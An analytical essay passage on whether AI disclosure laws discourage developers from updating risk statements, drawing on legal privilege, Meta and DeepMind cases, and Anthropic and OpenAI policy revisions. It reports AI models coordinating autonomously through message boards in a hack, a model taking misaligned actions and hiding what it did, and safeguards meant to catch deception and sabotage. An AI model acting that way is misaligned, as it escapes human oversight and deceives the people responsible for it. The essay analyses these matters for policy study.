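The research gives some reason to expect that legal exposure would make developers more willing to raise a risk estimate if someone could sue them for hiding the danger. It should also make them slower to lower an estimate, because that resembles an optimistic forecast, and more reluctant to publish numbers. None of these studies examined cases where companies loosened a promise or clarified their wording, so they provide little evidence of how a legal threat affects either.

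A company's incentive to warn investors early about poor earnings depends heavily on the near certainty that they will soon find out anyway. It can hide the earnings only until its next quarterly report, usually less than three months away. An AI developer with an alarming test result often has no fixed date on which outsiders will learn about it, so it has less to gain from disclosing it first. After an incident that another organization already knows about, such as the Hugging Face hack, the developer's position is closer to that of a company with poor earnings.

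Earnings are also easy to check. If a company forecasts a profit of $1 a share, its accounts will show whether it was right. If a developer says the risk of catastrophe is "very low" and no catastrophe happens, the rating could still have been too low. Outsiders can repeat some tests or inspect the developer's reasoning, but they may never prove that the rating was mistaken. A developer therefore risks less by publishing an honest estimate, but also by leaving an outdated one in place.

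Canada's experience may apply more directly to AI developers. Companies there complained that they didn't know which methods of measurement would satisfy the law on environmental claims, even though some established methods exist. AI developers have fewer agreed methods for measuring catastrophic risk, so a law that required a recognized method for every risk rating could lead them to delete sound estimates along with unsound ones.

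Many developers, including OpenAI, also lack a public share price that bad news could lower. Google's parent company and Meta have public shares, but the price depends on much more than the dangers of their models, and investors might not react if a model were rated a higher biological-weapons risk. The people such a weapon could hurt might not own shares in any of these companies. Developers may therefore respond more to state attorneys general, injured users and large customers, whose lawsuits this research doesn't cover.

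Companies may disclose some information privately instead of publicly. *Why Disclose Privately?* reports that managers gave stock analysts more private warnings of poor earnings when the risk of shareholder lawsuits increased. AI developers can similarly give confidential warnings to the EU's AI Office and California's Office of Emergency Services, and a researcher who studied only public documents would mistake such a warning for silence.

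The small number of AI developers is another obstacle. Nelson and Pritchard followed 293 companies for up to 15 years, whereas METR's 2025 survey listed only twelve developers with a safety policy. SB 53 also began to apply to all the large developers on the same day. One new model or serious incident could easily change how often twelve companies revise their statements, so researchers can't yet use statistics to separate the law's effect from that of other events in 2026.

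## How companies review risk statements before publication

If disclosure laws discourage AI developers from updating their risk statements, they do so through the lawyers, managers and press officers who review researchers' findings before publication. Because there are so few developers to compare, the best evidence of why a statement was late or vague may be its drafts and the emails about it. Developers publish little about their internal reviews, so much of the evidence comes from investigations of cyberattacks and from Meta's research on children.

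### From a test result to a public statement

In the earlier example, a developer's public claim about its biological-weapons filters became outdated. In June, the researcher who found the weakness repeats her test and writes in a memo, "The filters fail against simple rewording. We should restrict access until we fix them."

After an employee writes a memo about a risk, the head of her team may reasonably ask for more tests. A lawyer then checks whether the memo makes the company's earlier statements misleading, and whether any law or contract requires the company to disclose the finding. The lawyer also considers how the memo could be used against the company. The word "fail" sounds like an admission, the date shows when the company knew, and the advice to restrict access will look bad in court if the company ignores it. If the company is about to sell shares, its lawyers also have to consider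 the limits on publicity before an offering.

A company's security staff check whether an announcement would teach criminals how to exploit the problem it describes. The policy team considers how regulators will react, and the communications team considers reporters and customers. An executive then decides what to publish. The final statement might read, "We have identified opportunities to strengthen certain safeguards."

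Five reviewers who each take a week add five weeks if they work one after another, but might add only one if they work at the same time. Together they may soften a statement without anyone planning it, as when the lawyer removes "fail," the security team removes the method, and the communications team removes an alarming number. The company can also leave out a finding entirely if someone decides it is too preliminary to mention or nobody approves the follow-up test. Even someone who read every edit might not learn the motive, since a lawyer and a marketing manager could both want to delete "fail" for different reasons.

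### Attorney-client privilege

In an American lawsuit, each side can usually make the other hand over relevant documents. *Attorney-client privilege* exempts confidential communications between a client and a lawyer about legal advice. A related rule protects documents that lawyers and their consultants prepare because they expect a lawsuit.

Attorney-client privilege exists to let clients be frank with their lawyers. A developer can ask its lawyer whether an old safety claim has become misleading without creating evidence for its opponents, and the lawyer can tell it to correct the claim. In a 2025 order in *District of Columbia v. Meta Platforms, Inc.*, a judge of the Superior Court of the District of Columbia quoted an old remark that about half of a decent lawyer's work is "telling would-be clients that they are damned fools and should stop."

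But privilege protects the conversation, not the underlying facts. The researcher couldn't keep her test results secret by copying a lawyer on the memo, because testing is an ordinary part of the company's business. The company can also lose the privilege if it shares the legal advice with outsiders, and it can be penalized for destroying the memo once a lawsuit is likely. So a lawyer who wants to be sure a jury never reads such a memo has a reason to prefer that nobody writes it.

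### Security reports that nobody wrote

*How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023), based on 69 interviews with lawyers, technical investigators, insurers, regulators and others, found that lawyers often give this kind of advice after cyberattacks. A hacked company often calls a lawyer first, and the lawyer then hires the investigators, partly in the hope that privilege will cover their work.

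Having a law firm direct an investigation doesn't always keep the findings confidential. In 2019, the bank Capital One lost the personal data of 100 million customers. Its law firm directed an investigation by the security company Mandiant, which wrote a report on what had gone wrong and what to fix. In 2020, a federal court ordered the bank to give the report to the people suing it, because the bank hadn't shown that the report would have been substantially different without a lawsuit. The court pointed out that the bank had a contract with Mandiant before the attack, and that it had made the report harder to protect by sharing it with technical staff and managers who could use the findings.

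Many lawyers responded by asking for fewer reports. All 23 lawyers in the study said they didn't always encourage a written final report, and about half said they normally told investigators not to write one. One lawyer estimated that 75% of cases produced a written report before the Capital One ruling and at most 25% did afterward. An investigator estimated that fewer than 5% of cases produced a formal report, because a report would have to "document all the screw ups."

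When lawyers did want a report, they edited it heavily. One asked for "no adjectives, no adverbs." A former investigator recalled arguing for two or three days over whether to call a server vulnerable. Lawyers were especially wary of written recommendations. If investigators propose nine improvements, the client makes only three, and one of the other six might have stopped the next attack, the report becomes evidence of negligence.

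Investigators told Schwarcz and colleagues that spoken advice gets garbled or is lost when the employee who heard it leaves. One pointed out that a list of 7,000 internet addresses can't be delivered aloud. Without a written report, technical staff also lack a document they could use to ask their bosses for money. Lawyers were least likely to want a report when the client's security had been very poor, so the companies that could have learned the most from one often didn't get it.

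Many of the lawyers thought oral briefings were good enough, and some dismissed the recommendations as boilerplate or advertising for more services. Other interviewees suspected that law firms specializing in cyberattacks exaggerate the importance of privilege because it keeps the firms in charge. If so, some of what looks like legal caution serves the lawyers' own commercial interests.

Schwarcz and colleagues acknowledge that interviews can't establish how common a practice is or prove its cause. They also didn't interview companies' own general counsel, who are likely to have a say in an AI developer's risk statements. But the lawyers they did interview were describing their own conduct and had no obvious reason to invent advice that left their clients less secure.

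The study found much weaker effects on routine pre-attack security checks, which courts rarely treat as privileged. Lawyers toned down some reports from these checks, and one told a security team to leave a damning report as a draft. Most interviewees still thought companies kept doing the checks because the benefits outweighed the legal risk.

An AI developer's tests before a release resemble those routine checks, while its investigation after an incident such as the Hugging Face hack is closer to the response to a cyberattack. The pressure to avoid written records is therefore probably greatest when the public most needs a revised statement. Regulation can encourage companies to keep such records. Some of the lawyers said they would ask for a full report if a client had to satisfy a regulator, and the EU code's requirement for written incident reports should have a similar effect.

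### Meta's research on children

In September 2025, six current and former Meta researchers accused the company's lawyers of controlling research on harm to its users, including children. One of them, Jason Sattizahn, told the Senate in a written statement that Meta tightened its controls after Frances Haugen, a former employee, disclosed internal research on teenagers' mental health in 2021 (Sattizahn, 2025). Researchers on sensitive subjects then needed a lawyer's approval at every stage, he said. He alleged that Meta blocked some questions, softened or erased findings, and limited who inside the company could read them.

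Jason Sattizahn surveyed users of Meta's virtual-reality headsets, and 44% reported some kind of harm in the previous three weeks. He testified that Meta made him describe this as an industry-wide problem, then removed questions about psychological harm from his research. In written answers to senators, *Questions for the Record for Jason Sattizahn* (2025), he recalled a company lawyer saying, "I know, this is ridiculous, but we have to do it." He also alleged that Meta had him erase evidence that children in Germany had received sexual demands through its headsets.

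A letter from the Office of Senator Blackburn quotes guidance that researchers must not ask teenagers questions that might lead them to discuss dieting or body image. A survey that avoids such questions produces few findings that a lawyer would later want to delete.

Meta denied the allegations, which its spokeswoman called a few examples "stitched together to fit a predetermined and false narrative." Savage (2025), another former researcher, rejected that description in *Questions for the Record for Cayce Savage*. Meta disputed that lawyers could approve or reject projects and said they never edited results. It also said it had approved almost 180 studies of safety and well-being in virtual reality since 2022. Meta added that privacy law requires companies to delete data collected from children under 13 without a parent's consent, which would also be a legal motive for deletion, but a very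 different one from hiding evidence. Sattizahn replied that in the interview at issue, the child's mother had consented and the researchers had neither questioned the child nor collected identifying details.

The strongest evidence of lawyers' motives comes from Meta's internal documents. The Superior Court of the District of Columbia examined four of them, dated between November 2022 and July 2023, in a consumer-protection case. In two, researchers passed on lawyers' advice to remove findings about teenagers' vulnerability because government investigators might use them. Another described lawyers' efforts to block or redesign research because of the litigation risk. Judge Yvonne Williams ruled that privilege didn't protect the documents because of the *crime-fraud exception*, which removes privilege when a client uses legal advice to further a crime, fraud or similar misconduct. She found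 probable cause but did not decide whether Meta had committed misconduct.

Meta disagreed with the ruling and said that "no research findings were deleted or destroyed," according to Engadget's *Meta lawyers tried to block internal research showing teen harm, judge rules*. In July 2026 an appeals court refused to overturn the ruling, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), which had opposed it. The court held only that Williams had made no "clear and indisputable error," so it may not have fully agreed with her.

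Federal judges in California have been more willing to accept Meta's privilege claims. In January 2026, one ruled that the crime-fraud exception didn't apply to certain documents about research on young users (Field, *No Crime-Fraud Exception For Meta Docs In Discovery Row*, 2026). In May, a magistrate judge let Meta withhold messages in which its lawyers urged changes to a slide deck, but ordered it to hand over the original deck (Daily Journal, *Judge rejects bid to pierce Meta privilege claims in social media MDL*, 2026).

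In August, Chief Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers went further, saying that a lawyer's comments on ongoing research are business advice and aren't protected by privilege. Daily Journal's *Meta judge draws line between legal, business advice in privilege fight* (2026) reports that she still planned to consider each message separately and doubted whether Sattizahn's work on virtual reality was relevant to a case about Facebook and Instagram. She also said that even if a lawyer's instruction to change a report was privileged, a witness could generally tell the jury what the report said before the change.

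If other judges follow her, softening a draft will become riskier for AI developers, because a jury could compare the draft with the published version. A cautious lawyer could respond by editing less, or by discouraging people from writing the first draft.

Meta also had commercial reasons to avoid bad findings. Sattizahn testified that managers rejected safety features because they feared people would use the products less. A Meta data analyst told a Tennessee jury that research should stay internal because outsiders would misinterpret it, which is mainly a concern about reputation (Law360's *Meta Should Keep Research Internal, Data Whiz Tells Jury*). But these motives don't easily explain advice that specifically mentions investigators and lawsuits, so fear of liability probably shaped some of the research too.

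Such caution doesn't necessarily protect a company from lawsuits. Meta reached a $17.1 billion settlement with 29 states mid-trial, according to Law360's *How States' 'Perry Mason Moment' Led To $17B Meta Deal*. The settlement doesn't prove the researchers' allegations.

### Slower publication at Google DeepMind

In April 2025 the Financial Times, citing seven current and former scientists, reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder to publish research (The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025)). "Strategic" papers on generative AI had to wait six months, and researchers often had to persuade several colleagues that a paper was worth publishing, according to Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025). The stricter review was meant to protect the company's commercial advantage over competitors, according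 to a summary of the report in *Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025).

Requiring several approvals can stop many papers even if each reviewer approves most of them. If four people must all agree, and each independently approves nine papers in ten, only about two-thirds get through. A paper that reveals a new danger could face the same delay as one that reveals a valuable technique, even if no lawyer is involved.

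Google was also late with the safety report for its Gemini 2.5 Pro model that spring. It told Fortune (2025) on April 2 that it had tested the model before releasing it and that a report was "forthcoming," but a week later it still hadn't published one. If the tests were finished, the delay must have come from writing, reviewing or approving the report. Fortune noted that OpenAI had published the system card for its Deep Research model weeks late. Either lawyers or a rushed launch could have caused each delay.

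Google executives had earlier promised a questionnaire that would sort projects by risk, so that most papers wouldn't need extra vetting, ARY News reported. The promise followed an outcry over the company's rejection of work by two prominent researchers, whom it also ousted. A developer could sort revisions the same way, letting one person approve a corrected token limit in a system card but sending a changed risk rating to every reviewer.

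### What review is good for

A researcher's first alarming result may be wrong. If a developer publishes several warnings and then withdraws them, readers will stop acting on later ones. Some lawyers in the cybersecurity study complained that security firms put too many red labels on their assessments to win more work. Where that was true, toning the reports down made them more accurate.

Reviewers can also separate the fact that a safeguard has a weakness, which the public needs to know, from the instructions for exploiting it. Publishing those instructions could get someone killed.

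Legal review can also lead to more disclosure. A lawyer may be the only person at the company who remembers an old claim on its website. If the SEC's allegations about SolarWinds were right, a reviewer who compared the company's security page with its internal presentations could have saved SolarWinds a great deal of trouble. A developer that has its statements checked can also more easily use SB 53's good-faith exception.

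If reviewers mainly look for errors, some of their edits should make a statement more alarming. But every edit Sattizahn describes made Meta's findings less damaging.

### Anthropic's published procedure

Under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's experts draft each Risk Report, and colleagues then look for weak arguments and missing evidence. Anthropic says it will usually also ask trusted outsiders for comments. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, make the final decision. They then send the report to the board of directors and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company. If the decision to go ahead depends heavily on the argument that rivals' models already pose similar risks, the board and the trust must also approve the report.

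The directors also receive the internal criticism, so they can see objections that the final text plays down. The procedure doesn't mention lawyers or communications staff, though they very likely read at least some reports before publication.

Anthropic's policy says it may remove material from the public version of a report to meet legal obligations, protect trade secrets, keep dangerous information from criminals or preserve someone's privacy. The list, which the policy describes as incomplete, doesn't include fear of liability. The company promises to disclose every redaction and aims to give a brief reason for each. This makes it harder to cut a passage from a finished report unnoticed, but it doesn't reveal what reviewers softened in earlier drafts.

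Anthropic's policy requires outside review only if a report is significantly redacted and covers a model that can automate or dramatically speed up AI research, or if the trust asks for a review. Reviewers receive an almost complete report, and Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days, including whether the redactions were reasonable. A review requested by the trust may be private.

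The policy also sets a deadline for disclosing some risks between scheduled reports. If Anthropic determines that a model it uses internally poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds than any it has publicly analyzed, it must publish an analysis within 30 days. The 30 days begin with that determination, so a long internal argument can postpone the deadline. A new finding about an older model can generally wait for the next scheduled report. Anthropic promises to publish changes to the policy itself by the day they take effect, though SB 53 would allow it another 30 days.

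### What employees can reveal

A reviewer who softens a finding has to consider that people who saw the original may disclose the change. SB 53 makes this more likely by protecting employees who work on catastrophic risk. Anthropic also promises to let staff report violations of its policy anonymously, to protect them from retaliation, and not to use non-disparagement agreements to discourage them from raising safety concerns publicly. Any employee who receives the unredacted Risk Report might notice if the public version is misleading.

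These protections matter because objecting can be frightening. Sattizahn says Meta's lawyers told researchers who resisted changes to their work that following legal advice was the only way to avoid "negative outcomes" for themselves.

Privilege still limits what an employee can say in court, because the privilege belongs to the company. The Daily Journal reported that a state judge in Los Angeles restricted Sattizahn's testimony in a related case. Whistleblowers can also do little when a company never ran the test. An employee can reveal that a manager refused to approve it, but not what it would have found.

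Leaks can make a company more secretive. After Haugen's disclosures, Sattizahn says, lawyers reviewed and edited nearly every report he published at Meta. If a law protects whistleblowers but doesn't require companies to run tests and keep the results, a company that fears leaks may write less down.

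## What AI developers have done since the laws took effect

Outsiders can see when a developer publishes or changes its risk statements, though rarely how it reviews them. SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026, so the public record since late 2025 is a small first test of the three views.

### Two sets of promises

In December 2025, Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework, which describes how the company assesses and limits the risks of cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, and models that sabotage its work or escape its control. Anthropic said it would use the framework to comply with SB 53 and other laws, while its Responsible Scaling Policy would remain voluntary and might go beyond the law or differ from it.

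In the same announcement, Anthropic praised SB 53, saying it would stop developers from quietly abandoning their safety commitments. Two months later, Anthropic revised its voluntary policy and dropped its promise to pause. It explained the change publicly and at length, but SB 53 probably didn't require it to, because the duty to publish and justify changes applies to the compliance document rather than the voluntary policy.

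OpenAI made the same division on May 28, 2026, when it announced a separate document for legal requirements (OpenAI, 2026). The *Frontier Governance Framework* is OpenAI's official framework under SB 53 and the public summary of the one it keeps for the EU code of practice. The company still sets out its own approach in its older *Preparedness Framework* (2025), whose second version dates from April 2025.

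OpenAI defines the most dangerous level of hacking ability in nearly the same words in both documents but commits to different responses. In the Preparedness Framework, it promises to "halt further development" of a model at that level, called "Critical," until it has specified strong enough safeguards. In the compliance document, it describes the corresponding tier and gives some examples but doesn't list required safeguards. Elsewhere in that document, it promises "appropriate" measures and says it won't deploy a model if the remaining risk is unacceptable. California would find it much easier to prove that OpenAI had broken the promise to halt than either of these promises.

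The chilling-effect view predicts this split, since a company that fears fines will keep its most demanding promises out of the document that the state can enforce. But the companies also have a practical reason for it. Anthropic's voluntary policy concerns threats to humanity's existence or to global stability, which are far worse than the smallest catastrophes that SB 53 covers. The compliance document is broader in some ways, since it covers cyberattacks, for which the voluntary policy sets no threshold. So Anthropic might have wanted two documents even if nobody could sue it.

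### How often each document changed

Anthropic published four versions of its voluntary policy in the 27 months before SB 53 took effect, and then five in less than five months:

| Version | Date in 2026 | Main changes | Effect on Anthropic's promises |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | February 24 | Dropped the promise to pause; added Risk Reports and public goals | Looser on safeguards, stricter on reporting |
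| 3.1 | April 2 | Clarified the threshold for automated AI research; stated that the company may pause even when the policy doesn't require it | Mostly clarification |
| 3.2 | April 29 | Let the Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews and approve the reviewers | Stricter |
| 3.3 | May 26 | Redefined the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons | Mixed |
| 3.4 | July 8 | Narrowed the threshold for automated AI research; let fewer employees see fully unredacted reports; required the company to disclose redactions | Mixed |

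Between April and July, Anthropic changed its weapons threshold in a way that made it easier to reach in one respect and harder in another. In April, a model crossed the threshold if it could "significantly help" a team cause damage "far beyond" that of COVID-19. In the July version, the damage need only be comparable to that of COVID-19. But the model must now be able to replace one of the world's leading specialists, of whom there may be only hundreds, which is a harder test than significantly helping a team.

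The July change to the research threshold is easier to classify. Suppose AI progress would have fallen to half its usual speed without AI tools, but the tools keep it at the usual speed. Progress is then twice as fast as it would be without AI, which could have crossed the threshold under the April wording. It doesn't under the July wording, because progress must also be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate Anthropic has seen without significant help from AI. Anthropic wrote in its changelog that it wants to detect the start of "dramatic recursive self-improvement," and that AI tools that only offset a slowdown might never lead to acceleration.

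That is a reasonable technical argument, but raising the threshold also benefits the company by postponing compulsory outside review and a duty to match competitors' precautions. Both can apply once a model crosses the threshold and counts as "highly capable."

These frequent revisions are hard to explain if the laws simply discourage updates. But Anthropic may revise its voluntary policy freely because doing so carries less legal risk than revising its compliance document. If so, it would revise the compliance document less often. The only public sign that the compliance document has changed is a difference in how Anthropic describes it. In December, Anthropic did not list harmful manipulation among the risks the document covers, but by July its transparency page did. The company may have expanded the document to satisfy the EU code, or it may only have described it more fully.

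OpenAI's compliance framework may also have stayed the same. ConductAtlas (2026), which tracks changes to companies' web pages, compared OpenAI's page about the framework on July 21 and August 11. Only a list of featured articles had changed, although OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face hack and warned about a dangerous new model around that time. The framework itself is a separate file, so OpenAI could have edited it without changing the page.

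In August 2026, OpenAI's voluntary policy was still in its second version, published 16 months earlier. The same state law applied to OpenAI and Anthropic during 2026, so the law alone can't explain why Anthropic revised its voluntary policy five times while OpenAI was still working on its next version. This favors the view that the law matters little, but the comparison is imperfect because critics were treating OpenAI's policy as legally binding in early 2026.

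### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

When OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex on February 5, it treated the model as having "High" hacking ability. Under the Preparedness Framework, that rating calls for several protections, including safeguards against misalignment when OpenAI uses the model on a large scale internally. These safeguards are meant to catch a model that deceives the company, hides its abilities or sabotages research.

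The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had violated its own framework, and therefore SB 53, by releasing the model without those safeguards. OpenAI replied that it was "confident" it had complied (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). It argued that the safeguards were necessary only if a model combined High hacking ability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked that autonomy.

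OpenAI had anticipated the objection in a note in the system card. It said it had "recently realized" that the framework's wording was ambiguous and could be read as requiring the safeguards for every High-rated model. It explained its "intended meaning" and promised to make this more explicit in future versions.

The system card contains evidence for both sides. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no robust test for long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes. The model completed 80% of a set of simulated network attacks, compared with about 53% for its predecessor. OpenAI wrote that the model's performance suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy." A US government testing center found that the model kept making progress after tens of hours. But an outside company, Irregular, found that the model solved none of the challenges in a test of planning and carrying out multi-stage attacks.

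OpenAI also disclosed that it monitored the model's internal use only after the fact, and that this wouldn't be adequate for a formal report on the safeguards. A company mainly concerned with avoiding lawsuits would probably have left out that admission and the remark about autonomy.

Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, said the framework didn't look ambiguous to him. He thought OpenAI was claiming ambiguity to avoid admitting that it had neither followed its plan nor updated it before the release. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, pointed out how little SB 53 requires, since a company can choose its own plan and change it as needed.

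Johnston's point makes OpenAI's choice puzzling, because the company could have amended the framework before the release and published its reasons within 30 days. It may not have noticed the problem in time, or may not have wanted to delay the launch. An amendment could also have looked like an admission that the old text required the safeguards, whereas a note about "intended meaning" implied that nothing had changed. If OpenAI chose the note for that reason, its choice would support the chilling-effect view. Whether the note clarified the framework or weakened a promise depends on whether OpenAI or its critics read the old text correctly.

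There is also some evidence that disclosure laws prompt companies to revise their statements. OpenAI published the note five weeks after SB 53 took effect and before the Midas Project's allegations appeared in the press. Because the new law can turn a company's promises into legal obligations, OpenAI's lawyers had good reason to reread them, which could explain why the company had "recently" noticed the ambiguity.

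OpenAI was slow to make the clarification it promised. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was still rewriting its Preparedness Framework on August 18, more than six months after the promise, and no new version was widely known by early December. In May, however, OpenAI had named its other document as its framework under SB 53. Fortune had called OpenAI's commitments legally binding in February, but in July it described the Preparedness Framework as voluntary. OpenAI had apparently changed which document California could enforce before it fixed the disputed wording.

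The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, so nobody outside it knows whether the state accepted OpenAI's reading.

### OpenAI after the Hugging Face hack

The dispute resumed after the hack in July, which involved OpenAI's newly released GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model. The two models reportedly operated independently for days. Johnston said a model now clearly had long-range autonomy and asked where the safeguards were.

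Several experts also thought the models had reached the Critical level, at which OpenAI had promised to halt development. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has*, reported that OpenAI didn't answer specific questions about this but promised to publish a technical report after a review involving outside advisers. Johnston conceded that the definition of Critical left room for dispute, because it refers to finding unknown flaws "of all severity levels" and the flaws used in the hack may not have been severe enough.

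OpenAI was much quicker to issue a warning about its next model, Astra. On August 7, OpenAI wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it had concluded "last night" that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability. On September 1, it said in *Path to Astra* that it now believed the model met the Critical threshold.

SB 53 didn't require either announcement, because Astra wasn't yet on the market. Raising the rating also added costs and delayed research. Quiroz-Gutierrez reported that OpenAI paused some internal work on Astra and blamed its new safeguards for "great cost and delays to frontier research." According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), the company also paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a type of training. Monitoring alone was expected to add about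 20% to the computing cost of the work it covered.

Neither fear of lawsuits nor commercial pressure prevented this revision. The hack probably explains much of it. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites both the incident and the evidence about Astra as signs of growing risk. After the hack, outsiders were already asking about the Critical level, and OpenAI would have looked very bad if it had said nothing about Astra and Astra had then escaped too. A warning that a forthcoming model is extraordinarily good at finding security flaws may also interest customers who want those flaws fixed.

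OpenAI's treatment of the older models gives the chilling-effect view more support. The company called Astra the first model it had rated Critical, so it hadn't given GPT-5.6 Sol that rating after the hack. It may have been right about Sol, since a more capable model was involved in the attack. But saying that Sol had already reached that level would have invited the accusation that OpenAI had broken its promise to halt. A warning about Astra was less likely to draw that accusation because the company could announce new safeguards at the same time.

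OpenAI employees nonetheless disclosed more about the hack at a security conference in August, revealing that the models had coordinated through message boards without human involvement. SB 53 didn't cover the hack, though Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute told KQED that people would probably call the same conduct by a foreign state "a dangerous act of cyber-espionage." OpenAI couldn't have kept the hack secret for long once Hugging Face knew about it, but it could have withheld the detail about the message boards.

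In November, a month after eight states sued OpenAI, the company published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which includes a section on responding to and disclosing incidents. The lawsuits therefore didn't stop OpenAI from making public statements about risk, although describing a disclosure process is much safer than making a new admission. A better test will be how much detail the company gives about its next serious incident.

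### Anthropic's successive ratings

Anthropic's reports give the longest series of comparable ratings. In October 2025, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner et al., 2025) reported a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk that the company's deployed models would act on their own in ways that substantially contributed to a later catastrophe. Anthropic produced the report as practice for obligations it expected to have under its voluntary policy, and it published an outside review of the report by METR.

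In February 2026, Anthropic published another report on the risk of sabotage, this time by Claude Opus 4.6. The company had determined that the model did not cross the threshold that would have required such a report. But Anthropic said it was becoming harder to rule out with confidence that its models had crossed it, so it had promised to write the reports anyway. Its broader Risk Report that month also called the risk from misalignment "very low."

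Anthropic kept the same rating in April when it assessed its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, but its description became more worrying. The company had seen the model take misaligned actions to finish difficult tasks, and earlier versions had in rare cases hidden what they were doing.

The label therefore remained "very low" for about ten months, until the August report, while the text under it grew more cautious. The label could have stayed accurate during that time, because "very low" covers a range of probabilities and a risk can grow within it. Someone who suspects a chilling effect could argue instead that Anthropic was reluctant to change the one phrase that journalists and plaintiffs would quote. However, Anthropic said plainly in April that the risk was higher than for earlier models, which a company trying to hide the trend wouldn't have done.

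Anthropic also made a more awkward revision in the same August report. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the blog ai.rud.is, points out that the company retroactively made its February assessment of known types of chemical and biological weapons less favorable because of the eleven-month gap in its filters.

Anthropic published this correction while preparing to sell shares, although the chilling-effect view predicts that companies will avoid such corrections because they show that an earlier statement was wrong. The view that law prompts revision explains this well, because a company about to file a prospectus takes a serious legal risk if it leaves out a known problem. A simpler explanation is that Anthropic had already promised regular Risk Reports in its own policy, and the correction appeared in the next one.

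The timing is less impressive. The company closed the gap in April. If it also discovered the gap then, the public did not learn of it for about four months. Lawyers could have caused some of that delay, but the disclosure still came within the company's ordinary reporting schedule.

In October, while its share offering was pending, Anthropic also published an assessment of an incident in which one of its models misbehaved during a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. The limits on publicity before an offering evidently didn't stop the company from discussing an embarrassing failure.

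No developer is known to have lowered a major risk rating in this period. That fits the finding from research on corporate disclosure that legal exposure makes companies slow to withdraw warnings. It would also be expected because models became much more capable during the year.

### Weaker pledges across the industry

The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for strong action against catastrophic AI risk, publishes a regular index of developers' safety practices. For the July 2026 edition, seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, the reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or eliminated earlier commitments to pause development at specified danger levels, which they called "moving the goalposts."

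Anthropic received the highest grade, a C+. OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth. Elon Musk's xAI fell from fourth to seventh, with a failing grade, and didn't answer the institute's survey. The reviewers relied largely on public documents, so a company that publishes little may get a worse grade than its practices deserve. Several prominent members of the panel also share the institute's concerns about advanced AI, and other experts might have graded the same documents more generously.

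The finding about pauses depends less on the reviewers' opinions, because anyone can compare the old and new promises. It is consistent with the view that the law matters little, since four competitors weakened the same type of promise, the one that would put them at the greatest disadvantage if a rival didn't pause. In their analysis of Anthropic's February rewrite, Williams and Freund had worried that other companies would use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

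The law could have contributed too, because leaving a promise to pause in a framework is riskier once a state can fine the developer for breaking that framework. But some of these changes may predate SB 53, and the index grades compare the companies without showing when or why each one changed its pledge. To tell the explanations apart, a researcher would need to know the date of every change and whether the company removed the pause from a binding document, a voluntary one or both.

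### Why nobody can measure the effect yet

Developers make too few revisions for a simple comparison of yearly totals to show reliably whether a law had an effect. Suppose twelve developers each raise a risk estimate twice a year on average, for a total of 24, and a new law reduces that by a quarter, to 18. If revisions occur independently, about one year in eight would have 18 or fewer by chance, even without the law. In practice, revisions cluster after incidents such as the Hugging Face hack, which makes yearly totals even less predictable.

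Measuring how long companies take to revise their statements would be more informative than counting revisions. For each revision, researchers would need to know when employees found the new evidence, when executives approved a statement and when the public saw it. Outsiders usually know only the last date. OpenAI's August 7 announcement about Astra is unusual because the company also revealed when it had reached its conclusion.

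Regulators could fill in some of the missing dates. The EU's AI Office could compare each updated Model Report with the company's public statements and publish the average delay between the two, without identifying any company or danger. Researchers could use drafts of public statements to check whether reviewers had made them vaguer, though companies are unlikely to share drafts voluntarily.

Researchers would also need a comparison group. They could compare subjects within the same company, since SB 53 covers biological weapons but not ordinary conversations about self-harm. Suppose a developer took 40 days to publish bad news about either subject before the law, and now takes 50 days for weapons and 42 for self-harm. The two-day increase for self-harm would suggest that the company has become slower in general, leaving eight days of the weapons delay that the law might explain. Lawsuits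 like the Raines' complicate this comparison because they could delay statements about self-harm over the same period.

Researchers could also follow developers as their revenue passes $500 million and they become subject to SB 53's main duties. Developers will reach that threshold in different years, so researchers could compare those that have reached it with those that haven't yet. But there may be only a few such companies, and rapid growth could itself change how they handle publicity.

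All of these comparisons require saved copies of the old versions. Anthropic keeps its earlier policies online with marked-up copies of many of the changes, but companies can edit ordinary web pages without notice. Automated trackers like ConductAtlas can record when a page changed and which sentences the company added or removed. The trackers would also have to save linked documents, and researchers would still have to distinguish a changed risk rating from a new link to a blog post. If a developer never made a specific claim, a tracker would find nothing, so researchers would also have to measure how specific each company's statements were from the start.

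## Proposals to make revision legally safer

Lawmakers may have to write new rules before researchers can measure how existing ones affect AI developers. They can borrow from other fields that depend on up-to-date warnings, such as prescription drugs.

### How drug makers update their warnings

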